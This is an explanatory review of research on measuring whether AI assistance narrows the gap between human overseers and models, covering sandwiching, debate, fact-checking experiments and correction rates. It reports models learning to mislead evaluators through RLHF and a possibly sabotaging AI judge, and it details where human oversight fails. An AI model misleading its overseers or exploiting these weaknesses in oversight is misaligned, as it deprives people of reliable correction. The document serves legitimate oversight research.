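# Measuring whether AI assistance narrows or widens the gap between human and AI judgment

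## What the judgment gap is and what it would mean to narrow it

AI developers depend on people to judge whether their systems' work is good. During training, people grade or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People also check outputs for mistakes and signs of harmful behaviour, before a system's release and while it is in use. Software now does part of this grading, but the process still ultimately depends on people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

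An overseer is a person or group that judges whether an AI system's work is correct or safe. The judgment gap is the model's accuracy minus the overseer's accuracy on the same items. When it is positive, the model is right more often than the overseer. Some researchers hope to close the gap by giving overseers AI tools. This is difficult because a new model improves both the tools and the work under review.

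Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted somewhat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like it to maximise something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy that signal by covering the mess up. The user could judge the work well but lacks the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More time may not help there, because the model can have knowledge that the person lacks. Some researchers now prefer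 the term "amplified oversight" because, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out, "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of items.

### Why checking gets harder

Models produce longer and more complex outputs with each generation. Shi and colleagues add that people rate these outputs under time pressure and make mistakes, and training then builds those mistakes into the next model.

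RLHF may make a model's answers harder for people to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how often the same people misjudged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In two question-answering set-ups, 71% and 76% of the evaluators made more errors with the RLHF-trained model. In programming 90% did, though the average increase in errors there only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result, since in question answering people used their full three minutes with both versions of the model.

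The volume of AI output is a separate problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect that there will be too much output to review long before experts become unable to understand it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Accuracy figures can't show that output went unreviewed, because they cover only the items that somebody judged.

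Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute and concluded that current oversight will probably degrade unless someone intervenes. Newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace it. The paper covers more than human accuracy. Much of today's monitoring, for example, works only because models reason in text that people can read, and future models may not reason this way.

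Developers nevertheless rely on human oversight in their safety arguments. In one such argument, Google DeepMind assumed that AI systems inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". Demonstrating it would require measuring what overseers get right.

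### The case for augmentation

Augmentation means giving the overseer AI tools that help with judging, while the overseer still makes the decision. Bowman and colleagues thought progress on scalable oversight would probably require this kind of help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates the idea with an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one. But if a second AI picks out a few lines that look wrong, a person can quickly decide whether those lines contain a flaw.

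The approach assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the original work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption openly and gives the example that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. The team trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, so on that task the critiques kept pace with the difficulty. However, the team found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore detect a flaw that its critique doesn't mention, and the person using the critique would still have less information than the model.

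Other designs aim to protect people from manipulation. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model watches a person's conversation with a possibly untrustworthy AI and privately advises the person. When AI systems help build the monitors and evaluators that later oversee AI, they are no longer independent of what they check. All such tools share this weakness, which the external review of DeepMind's safety case also raises.

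Jain and colleagues argue against handing the judging entirely to AI wherever it scores higher, because a sufficiently capable AI judge might sabotage the ratings and because people are right by definition about what people prefer. They also expect people to keep some strengths that models lack, though this is an empirical prediction that could turn out wrong in particular fields.

### The model as rival judge and as producer

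"People against the model" can mean comparing people with an AI that judges the same material, or testing whether they catch the errors of the AI that produced it. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment includes both. Google's Gemini models had written sentences in reply to users, and human raters and a separate AI fact-checker with access to a search engine each judged whether those sentences were accurate. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 75.1% for the average individual rater. The errors both had to catch were Gemini's false sentences.

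When an AI and a human judge the same items, the gap between them is the difference in their scores. That subtraction doesn't work when the AI produces the work and the human checks it. If a model gets 95 of 100 pieces of work right, an overseer who approves everything also scores 95% but catches no errors. More useful measures are how many of the five faulty pieces the overseer flags and how many of the 95 sound pieces they flag by mistake.

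People can do badly in one comparison and well in the other. The lawyers in the contract example could never draft as well as the AI, and might also be worse at judging whole contracts, yet still rule correctly on every flaw that a tool shows them. Conversely, overseers can match a rival judge's score but fail to catch many of the producer's errors, if they get the same items wrong as the producer does. The judgment gap refers to the rival-judge comparison, so it measures how well people judge relative to the model and is only indirect evidence of how many of the model's errors they would miss.

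### Uplift and the two gaps

The calculation uses three accuracies, which must all be measured on the same items with the same answer key.

- Unaided accuracy, $U$, is the share of items people judge correctly without AI help.
- Assisted accuracy, $A$, is the share they judge correctly with it.
- The model's accuracy, $M$, is the share the model judges correctly on its own.

From these follow

$$\text{uplift} = A - U$$

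$$\text{unaided gap} = M - U$$

$$\text{assisted gap} = M - A = \text{unaided gap} - \text{uplift}$$

All three results are in percentage points, and a negative gap means people are ahead. Bowman and colleagues' definition of scalable oversight roughly describes a situation in which the unaided gap is positive. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on AI help for human raters, also uses "uplift" for decisions that are better than the raters would make on their own.

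*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI's predictions, while the AI alone scored 73%. Uplift was 14 points, which cut the gap from 18 points to 4. The same experimenters also had people classify pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, so uplift was 9 points and the assisted gap was −17. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it, though the experiment didn't test this. If so, AI help works least well as oversight when the AI is better than the overseers, which is when they need help most.

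The gap also depends on whether the overseer is one person or a group, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without the group's size. In Jain and colleagues' data, the unaided gap is 12.6 points for individual raters. It shrinks to 7.1 points when several raters vote on each sentence, because the majority was right 80.6% of the time.

### Two meanings of "narrowing"

The following numbers are invented. They describe two successive generations of a model, with overseers whose tools run on the current generation.

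| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Assisted accuracy | 70% | 82% |
| Model's accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 22 points |
| Unaided gap | +5 points | +25 points |
| Assisted gap | −5 points | +3 points |

The tools have improved so much that uplift has more than doubled. Compared with no assistance, AI assistance narrows the gap in both generations, and by more in the second. Without the tools, the overseers in generation 2 would trail the model by 25 points instead of 3.

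Somebody who asks whether assisted overseers are keeping up should answer no. They were 5 points ahead of the model and are now 3 points behind. The model gained 20 points between generations and the assisted overseers gained 12, so the assisted gap moved by 8 points in the model's favour. In general

$$\text{change in assisted gap} = \text{change in } M - \text{change in } U - \text{change in uplift}$$

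and if people's own skill stays put, uplift has to grow faster than the model's accuracy for the gap to narrow over time. Growth in uplift alone settles nothing.

The two kinds of narrowing can also diverge in the opposite direction, with the unaided gap shrinking while assistance becomes less useful. When Jain and colleagues later tested a more practised pool of raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, which cut the gap with the AI fact-checker (87.7% accurate) from 12.6 points to 5. But showing raters the search results and evidence without the AI's verdict, previously the most effective form of help, no longer made a detectable difference on the items where the AI was least confident. These raters were compared with a fixed AI, and gaining on successive models would be harder.

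Published experiments mostly compare people using AI with people working without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the effects therefore measure uplift but not the gap. The tasks also extend well beyond oversight and include creative work.

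The 2024 analysis found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI, with figures of 0.64 and −0.23. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is little evidence that people are falling further behind, because the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies and their confidence intervals overlap.

### Questions the gap leaves open

If the overseers in generation 2 stopped judging and copied the model's answer every time, they would score 85%. Their uplift would rise from 22 points to 25 and their assisted gap would fall from 3 points to zero. Both figures would look better even though the overseers would no longer be overseeing the model. Accuracy therefore has to be used alongside other measurements that cover what it misses.

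- Do people still put the model right? The correction rate, which is the share of items the model gets wrong that people get right, would be zero for the copying overseers. Shi and colleagues found that this rate fell with both kinds of help they tested, even though overall accuracy rose with one of them.
- Would people notice the faults in work that a model produced? This is the producer comparison, and it calls for work with known errors in it. The hit rate is the share of real errors that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that they flag by mistake.
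- How does anyone know which answers are correct? In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use a model on a task and experts who know more than they do check the result. That stops working once no expert reliably knows more than the model.
- Is a gap of 3 points the same size at 60% accuracy as at 95%? Percentages suggest that it is. Statistical models that place test-takers and questions on one common scale may give a different answer.
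- Did the gap really change, or did the test? Repeating some questions unchanged in every round helps to separate the two. A separate record of unaided accuracy shows whether people's own skill has moved as well.
- Where does the gap lie? An average of +3 could mean 3 points in every subject, or a comfortable human lead in most subjects and a large deficit in one where mistakes are dangerous.

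## Testing people with and without AI help on the same tasks

In the basic experiment, researchers choose items whose correct answers they already know and measure how accurately people without AI help, people with AI help, and the model alone judge them. They then calculate the judgment gap from these three accuracies. Small choices in the design can change each accuracy by several percentage points.

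### Choices that move the scores

People can't judge the same item afresh a second time, so researchers have to vary something besides the help. Bowman and colleagues had the same people answer 100 questions with a chatbot and a different 100 without it. If one batch is easier, the resulting difference in accuracy looks like an effect of the chatbot, and with 100 questions chance alone can shift an accuracy by 4 points or more. Jain and colleagues gave the same sentences to different people, which works only if the groups are about equally skilled. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked each person for an answer before the help and again afterwards. This keeps both the people and the questions the same, but committing to an answer first may change how people use the help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing first reduced over-reliance,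 meaning that people less often accepted the model's answer when it was wrong and their own judgment would have been better.

The comparison also depends on what people may consult when they work "unaided". Jain and colleagues let their unaided raters search the web, while Bowman and colleagues did not. The same AI tool will usually look more useful if the people without it have no other sources to consult.

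Time spent on a task is hard to equalise because reading the help takes time. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, every form of help made people slower, so better answers might have come from the extra time. But the slowest raters, who saw only a list of search results, were no more accurate than raters who had no help, which is evidence against that explanation.

Pay can also affect uplift. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On a set of difficult sentences, unaided accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Accuracy with the most effective form of help was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they reduced uplift from 6 points, which was significant, to 3.5, which was not. An experiment that paid only one of its groups for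 accuracy could therefore misestimate uplift by a few points.

The last choice is whether to score individuals or majority votes. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, so a panel usually beats its average member. The relevant score depends on whether individuals or panels will oversee the AI in practice. Assisted and unaided panels should be the same size, since extra votes raise accuracy even without AI help.

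### Sandwiching

To test whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do, researchers need overseers who are less capable than the model and an answer key that is more reliable than it. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to get both. The leading language model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, had been trained on enough medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet, though not better than the best human advisers. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" such a model between two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model, using any tools except help from the more capable group, which then checks the result.

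Keeping the experts out until the end is essential. If their knowledge leaks into the tools, a success doesn't show that the method would work on problems where no experts exist.

In the comments on the proposal, one reader objected that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer work on a contract, the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The reader expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract than the two would together. Another reader pointed out that researchers can easily create non-experts by giving people who could do a task too little time, or by withholding facts they need. Both methods became common in later experiments.

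Bowman and colleagues ran the first version of this experiment in 2022, using an Anthropic chatbot and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU has exam questions from school, university and professional subjects. QuALITY has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
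|---|---|---|
| People alone, individually | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, individually | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, a result researchers call complementarity. The size of their lead over the model depends on how the researchers tested it. Individuals with the chatbot were about 18 points ahead when the researchers simply asked the model each question, but only 10 points ahead when the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and the researchers kept the best attempt. An experiment that prompts the model carelessly will overstate how much better assisted people do than the model.

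Voting also changes the results. On MMLU, four people voting without AI matched the best-prompted model, so there was no gap for AI help to close. On QuALITY, voting helped the panel little until it had the chatbot, when it scored 36 points higher than it had unaided.

The experiment was small and departed from Cotra's plan. Each test had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from MMLU, who scored 84%, and one from QuALITY, who scored 89%, because they beat the model without help. This fits sandwiching, which needs overseers who are worse than the model. With these two included, average unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The researchers also used existing answer keys instead of experts, and they revealed the correct answer after every question, which doesn't happen for real overseers. This feedback seems to have taught participants little,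 since their assisted accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

Overconfidence is a more serious worry. On MMLU, the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%. The panel was as certain as the scoring allowed on 84 of the 100 questions, and it got 19% of those wrong.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and doubted that people had been evaluating the model at all. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot (4.5 on average) than those who answered wrongly (5.6), and a second data set showed the same pattern. This could happen if people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot otherwise. With that strategy, a person and a model together do better than either alone, but only while people know things that the model doesn't, and the advantage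 shrinks as models learn more. The message counts can't confirm this explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. QuALITY showed no such pattern, so the doubt applies mainly to MMLU.

### Debate with a hidden text

Withholding information from people is an easy way to put them at a disadvantage to the model. Researchers have used it mostly to test debate, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The questions are usually about a story that only the debaters can read. The judge sees only their arguments and any passages they quote.

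Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consulting one person. They estimated that a judge could reach at most 92.5%. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When AI systems argued instead, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better.

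Hiding a text from the judge ensures that the judge knows less than someone who has read it, and gives researchers a reliable answer key. This setup can test whether an opponent helps the judge get facts from someone who has them. But the judge lacks only information, and can usually understand a quotation once someone provides it. Hidden-text experiments don't test cases where the judge also reasons less well than the model. For example, seeing every line of a mathematical proof doesn't help much if the judge can't follow it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass their human supervisors in other respects too.

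Jain and colleagues read the earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. They also tested a one-round debate with raters who could look up anything online. Those raters scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help, but the difference was not significant. This was a weak test of debate because the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides and raters had about twice as much text to read as with any other form of help.

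Debate can still help judges who already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though. In these experiments the consultant typically defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. A real model that picks its own answer is usually right more often than that. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%, and any method of oversight has to beat that figure to be worth using. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges advised by a modern model had scored higher than they would have by always agreeing with it.

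### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a combination of people and AI that beat a stronger AI judge. They tested it on realistic material, 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written to users. The AI judge was a version of Gemini that the team had trained as a fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict.

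The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. This measure worked fairly well, in that the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual raters scored 75.1%, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

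#### Sending uncertain items to people

The AI was more accurate than the human raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human raters. Using the human majority's verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement over the AI alone (p = .012).

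The gain follows from a short formula. If $s$ is the share of items sent to people, $P_s$ people's accuracy on those items and $M_s$ the model's accuracy on them, then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = M + s\,(P_s - M_s)$$

These figures give $87.7 + 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3$. People can therefore improve the result even if they are much worse than the AI on average, as long as they are better than it on the items they receive.

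The formula also shows that this method misses more than half of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The AI made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, so no person would look at them, and even perfect raters would have brought overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. This is a serious gap for overseers worried about a model that is confidently wrong or hides its mistakes. The team also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, so the improvement could be smaller on new material.

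#### Which help worked

In the second wave, the team gave the uncertain sentences to ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw the debate described above. The team warned all assisted raters that the information could be misleading.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved their scores on the 280 sentences. These raters scored 73.3%, compared with 67.3% for those with no help (p = .023). Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right helps explain why.

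| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

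The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, so the gains and losses from showing its verdict nearly cancelled out. On a set where it is right 90% of the time, the same display would produce a large uplift, even though each error would mislead people just as easily. Measuring uplift on easy material therefore tends to favor help that gets people to agree with the model.

The case for quotations alone is plausible but not settled. Nine forms of help were compared with the same baseline, so p = .023 for the best of them is modest evidence. Quotations did significantly better than the debate and than verdicts shown with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other forms.

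#### What practice changed

The team then collected more ratings with search results and quotations so that it could use majority votes. On the 280 sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%. As Jain and colleagues note, practice may explain some of the 2-point gain over the earlier 89.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the assisted ones were collected later, when people who had already taken part could do so again.

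The final wave had about 470 people in each of four groups. Unaided accuracy had reached 82.7% overall, and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1%, higher than assisted raters had scored in the second wave. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on those sentences to 70.0% (p = .004).

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
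|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Final wave, search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Final wave, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

The final wave had fewer ratings per sentence, so its votes aren't strictly comparable with those from earlier waves. But comparing people with and without help within that wave is fair. They added 2.6 points to the AI's accuracy without help and 2.8 with the best help available.

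Practice is the most likely reason for the rise in unaided accuracy. The raters had done this task before, and some had done similar work for other teams. The better raters may also have been the ones who kept coming back. It is unclear how much the improvement matters for panels, because the paper gives two figures for the first wave's majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. The final wave's majority scored 85.8%. If the appendix is right, panels barely improved, and voting had already corrected most of the mistakes that individual raters later learned to avoid with practice.

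Across all 1,918 sentences, people with AI help still did worse than the AI, so the assisted gap remained positive. The combination came out ahead only because the AI's confidence identified a subset of sentences where the gap was negative. Anyone repeating the experiment with a newer model would have to check whether such a subset still exists. The final wave also shows why each round needs its own unaided group. If the team had compared its later assisted raters with the first wave's unaided raters, it would have mistaken the effect of practice for a benefit of AI help.

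### When overseers already know the model's answer

Jain and colleagues got their best results by hiding the AI's verdict. Overseers often can't do that, because they are checking the model's own claim. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers selected the questions so that the model answered exactly three correctly. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. This narrowed their gap with the model's 75% from 20 points to 4, but they would have done significantly better by always copying the model's answer (p = .007). This is the opposite of what Bowman and colleagues found, on questions chosen so that people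 would have little knowledge of their own to contribute.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, against 69% for the rest). They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Participants also weren't responsible for all of the apparent corrections. In 20 of the 72 conversations where the model was originally wrong but the person reached the right answer, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer.

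The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everybody saw an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists didn't help, as people who had them scored 73% and people without them scored 74%. This may be partly because the lists were poor. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only about 40% of the suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

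Another ten people did the same research without any AI, and they also scored 73%. On this evidence, GPT-4's answers added almost nothing to what people could find online. But the group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of the ten beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Even so, the 16-point gain in the first experiment was measured against people's first guesses, and a web search might have produced much of the same gain.

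People who had seen GPT-4's answer were more confident in it after doing their research, including when it was wrong. This held even for a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People may have found support for a detail in the explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion.

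Misleading sources could have had the same effect if a quick search also leads to wrong answers on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they don't know what the AI said, and ten people are too few for that. Still, the finding is consistent with Jain and colleagues' second wave, in which raters went wrong when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict but not when they saw only its sources.

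### Helping before the work starts

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues tried helping people at an earlier stage. Their users ask an AI to build a website but can't specify everything they want or check the finished code. The system breaks the project into small decisions and asks users to choose between options or rank them, though they can also answer that they don't know or don't care. A model then writes a requirements document from the answers, and the score is the share of the user's actual requirements that the document meets.

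With GPT-5, the score rose from 0.50 after ordinary conversation to 0.67 with the structured questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.36 to 0.55, which is the 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight. Ordinary conversation was a poor baseline in that case, because Google's coding tool scored 0.46 without asking the user anything. The improvement over that score is about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score with the structured questions was only 0.02 higher than the score of Anthropic's coding tool without any conversation.

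Zhou and colleagues describe this as a sandwiching experiment, but AI models filled most of the human roles. One model simulated the non-expert user in all 37 main test cases, and another scored the documents in place of the experts. The only real user was a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the target as the questions went on, which is encouraging for the method. But the ten cases don't measure uplift, because there is no score for the same person writing requirements without AI help.

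## How often people correct the model when it is wrong

People can become more accurate with AI help just by agreeing with the AI more often. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 items correctly. An overseer working alone gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong, scoring 70%. When shown the model's answers, the overseer gets 76 of the 80 right but only 2 of the 20. Accuracy rises to 78% and the judgment gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the overseer now corrects 2 of the model's errors instead of 10.

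Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that comparing people alone with people plus AI can't show whether the person and the AI are combining their strengths or one is replacing the other. To find out, researchers have to sort the items by who was right.

### Four outcomes for every item

In 2026, Shi and colleagues compared human and AI judgments on 3,957 items from 8 datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and answering factual questions. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer for each item. This table compares people working without AI help with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four inner cells are calculated from the published totals and the 12.7% of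 items that only the people got right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Five measures come out of it.

- The correction rate is 12.7 / 34.7, or about 37% of the model's errors.
- Accuracy when the model is right is 49.8 / 65.3, or about 76%.
- The opportunity is the share of all items that people get right and the model gets wrong (12.7%).
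- The risk is the reverse, the share that the model gets right and people get wrong (15.5%).
- The ceiling is the accuracy of somebody who always picks whichever source is right. It equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity, 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

The first two measures need to be read together because, on yes-or-no questions, a person who always contradicted the model would correct every error but be wrong every time the model was right. Someone tossing a coin would correct half of the model's errors by chance. Some of the 12.7% is therefore probably luck, and reaching the ceiling would require knowing which lucky guesses to trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more realistic benchmark, the best result anyone could get from the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

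The two overall accuracies don determine any of these measures. With people at 62.5% and the model at 65.3%, the opportunity could be zero, if people were right only where the model was, or as high as 34.7%, if they were right on every item the model got wrong. The ceiling could therefore be between 65.3% and 100%, and would be about 87% if people and the model made mistakes independently. The actual ceiling is 9 points below that because people and models tend to fail on the same items.

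Even so, people's mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's than those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, Sonnet paired with people had a ceiling of 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Gemini, although people and Gemini were about equally accurate. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but the size of the potential gain is specific to these tasks, because the team chose datasets on which a trial model scored below 70% and discarded those that models had nearly mastered.

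### Fewer corrections with help

The team also tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but without the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into sub-questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each method with the model it used. Some entries are calculated from the published ones.

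| | No help, against Sonnet | Candidate answers | No help, against Gemini | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Model's accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| People's accuracy when the model is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
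| Ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With the sub-questions, people corrected roughly 315 of Gemini's errors instead of 525. They still went from about 1 point behind Gemini to about 1 point ahead, so the sub-questions would count as a success if judged by the gap alone.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill, but skill alone is unlikely to explain the results. A weaker group should do worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The same pattern appears when the team scores raters individually and weights the datasets equally. Accuracy on the model's errors was then 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with sub-questions.

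A second caveat is that the model was counted as wrong based on the answer it gave when working alone, which raters did not always see. On two datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when helping. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they were shown candidate answers, perhaps largely because the candidates were poor.

The team also fixed two errors in its data. On one dataset, the unaided group initially had about seven responses per question while the assisted groups had about three, and the unaided group's larger panel made help look worse. On another, the software discarded 26% of the unaided group's answers because of formatting but almost none from the group given sub-questions. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the sub-questions.

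Offering several candidate answers did little to keep people independent. On a lie-detection dataset, when the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the responses that used the list picked the right one, even though raters couldn't see the ranking. The justifications may have swayed them. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's main candidate answer was that the denial was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed. Raters given sub-questions often had little left to answer. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-questions.

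Failing to correct the model matters most when its errors concern safety. Given detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, people judged 89.7% correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with sub-questions. With help, they judged safe plans more accurately, so a score combining safe and unsafe plans would partly hide the increase in unsafe plans they approved.

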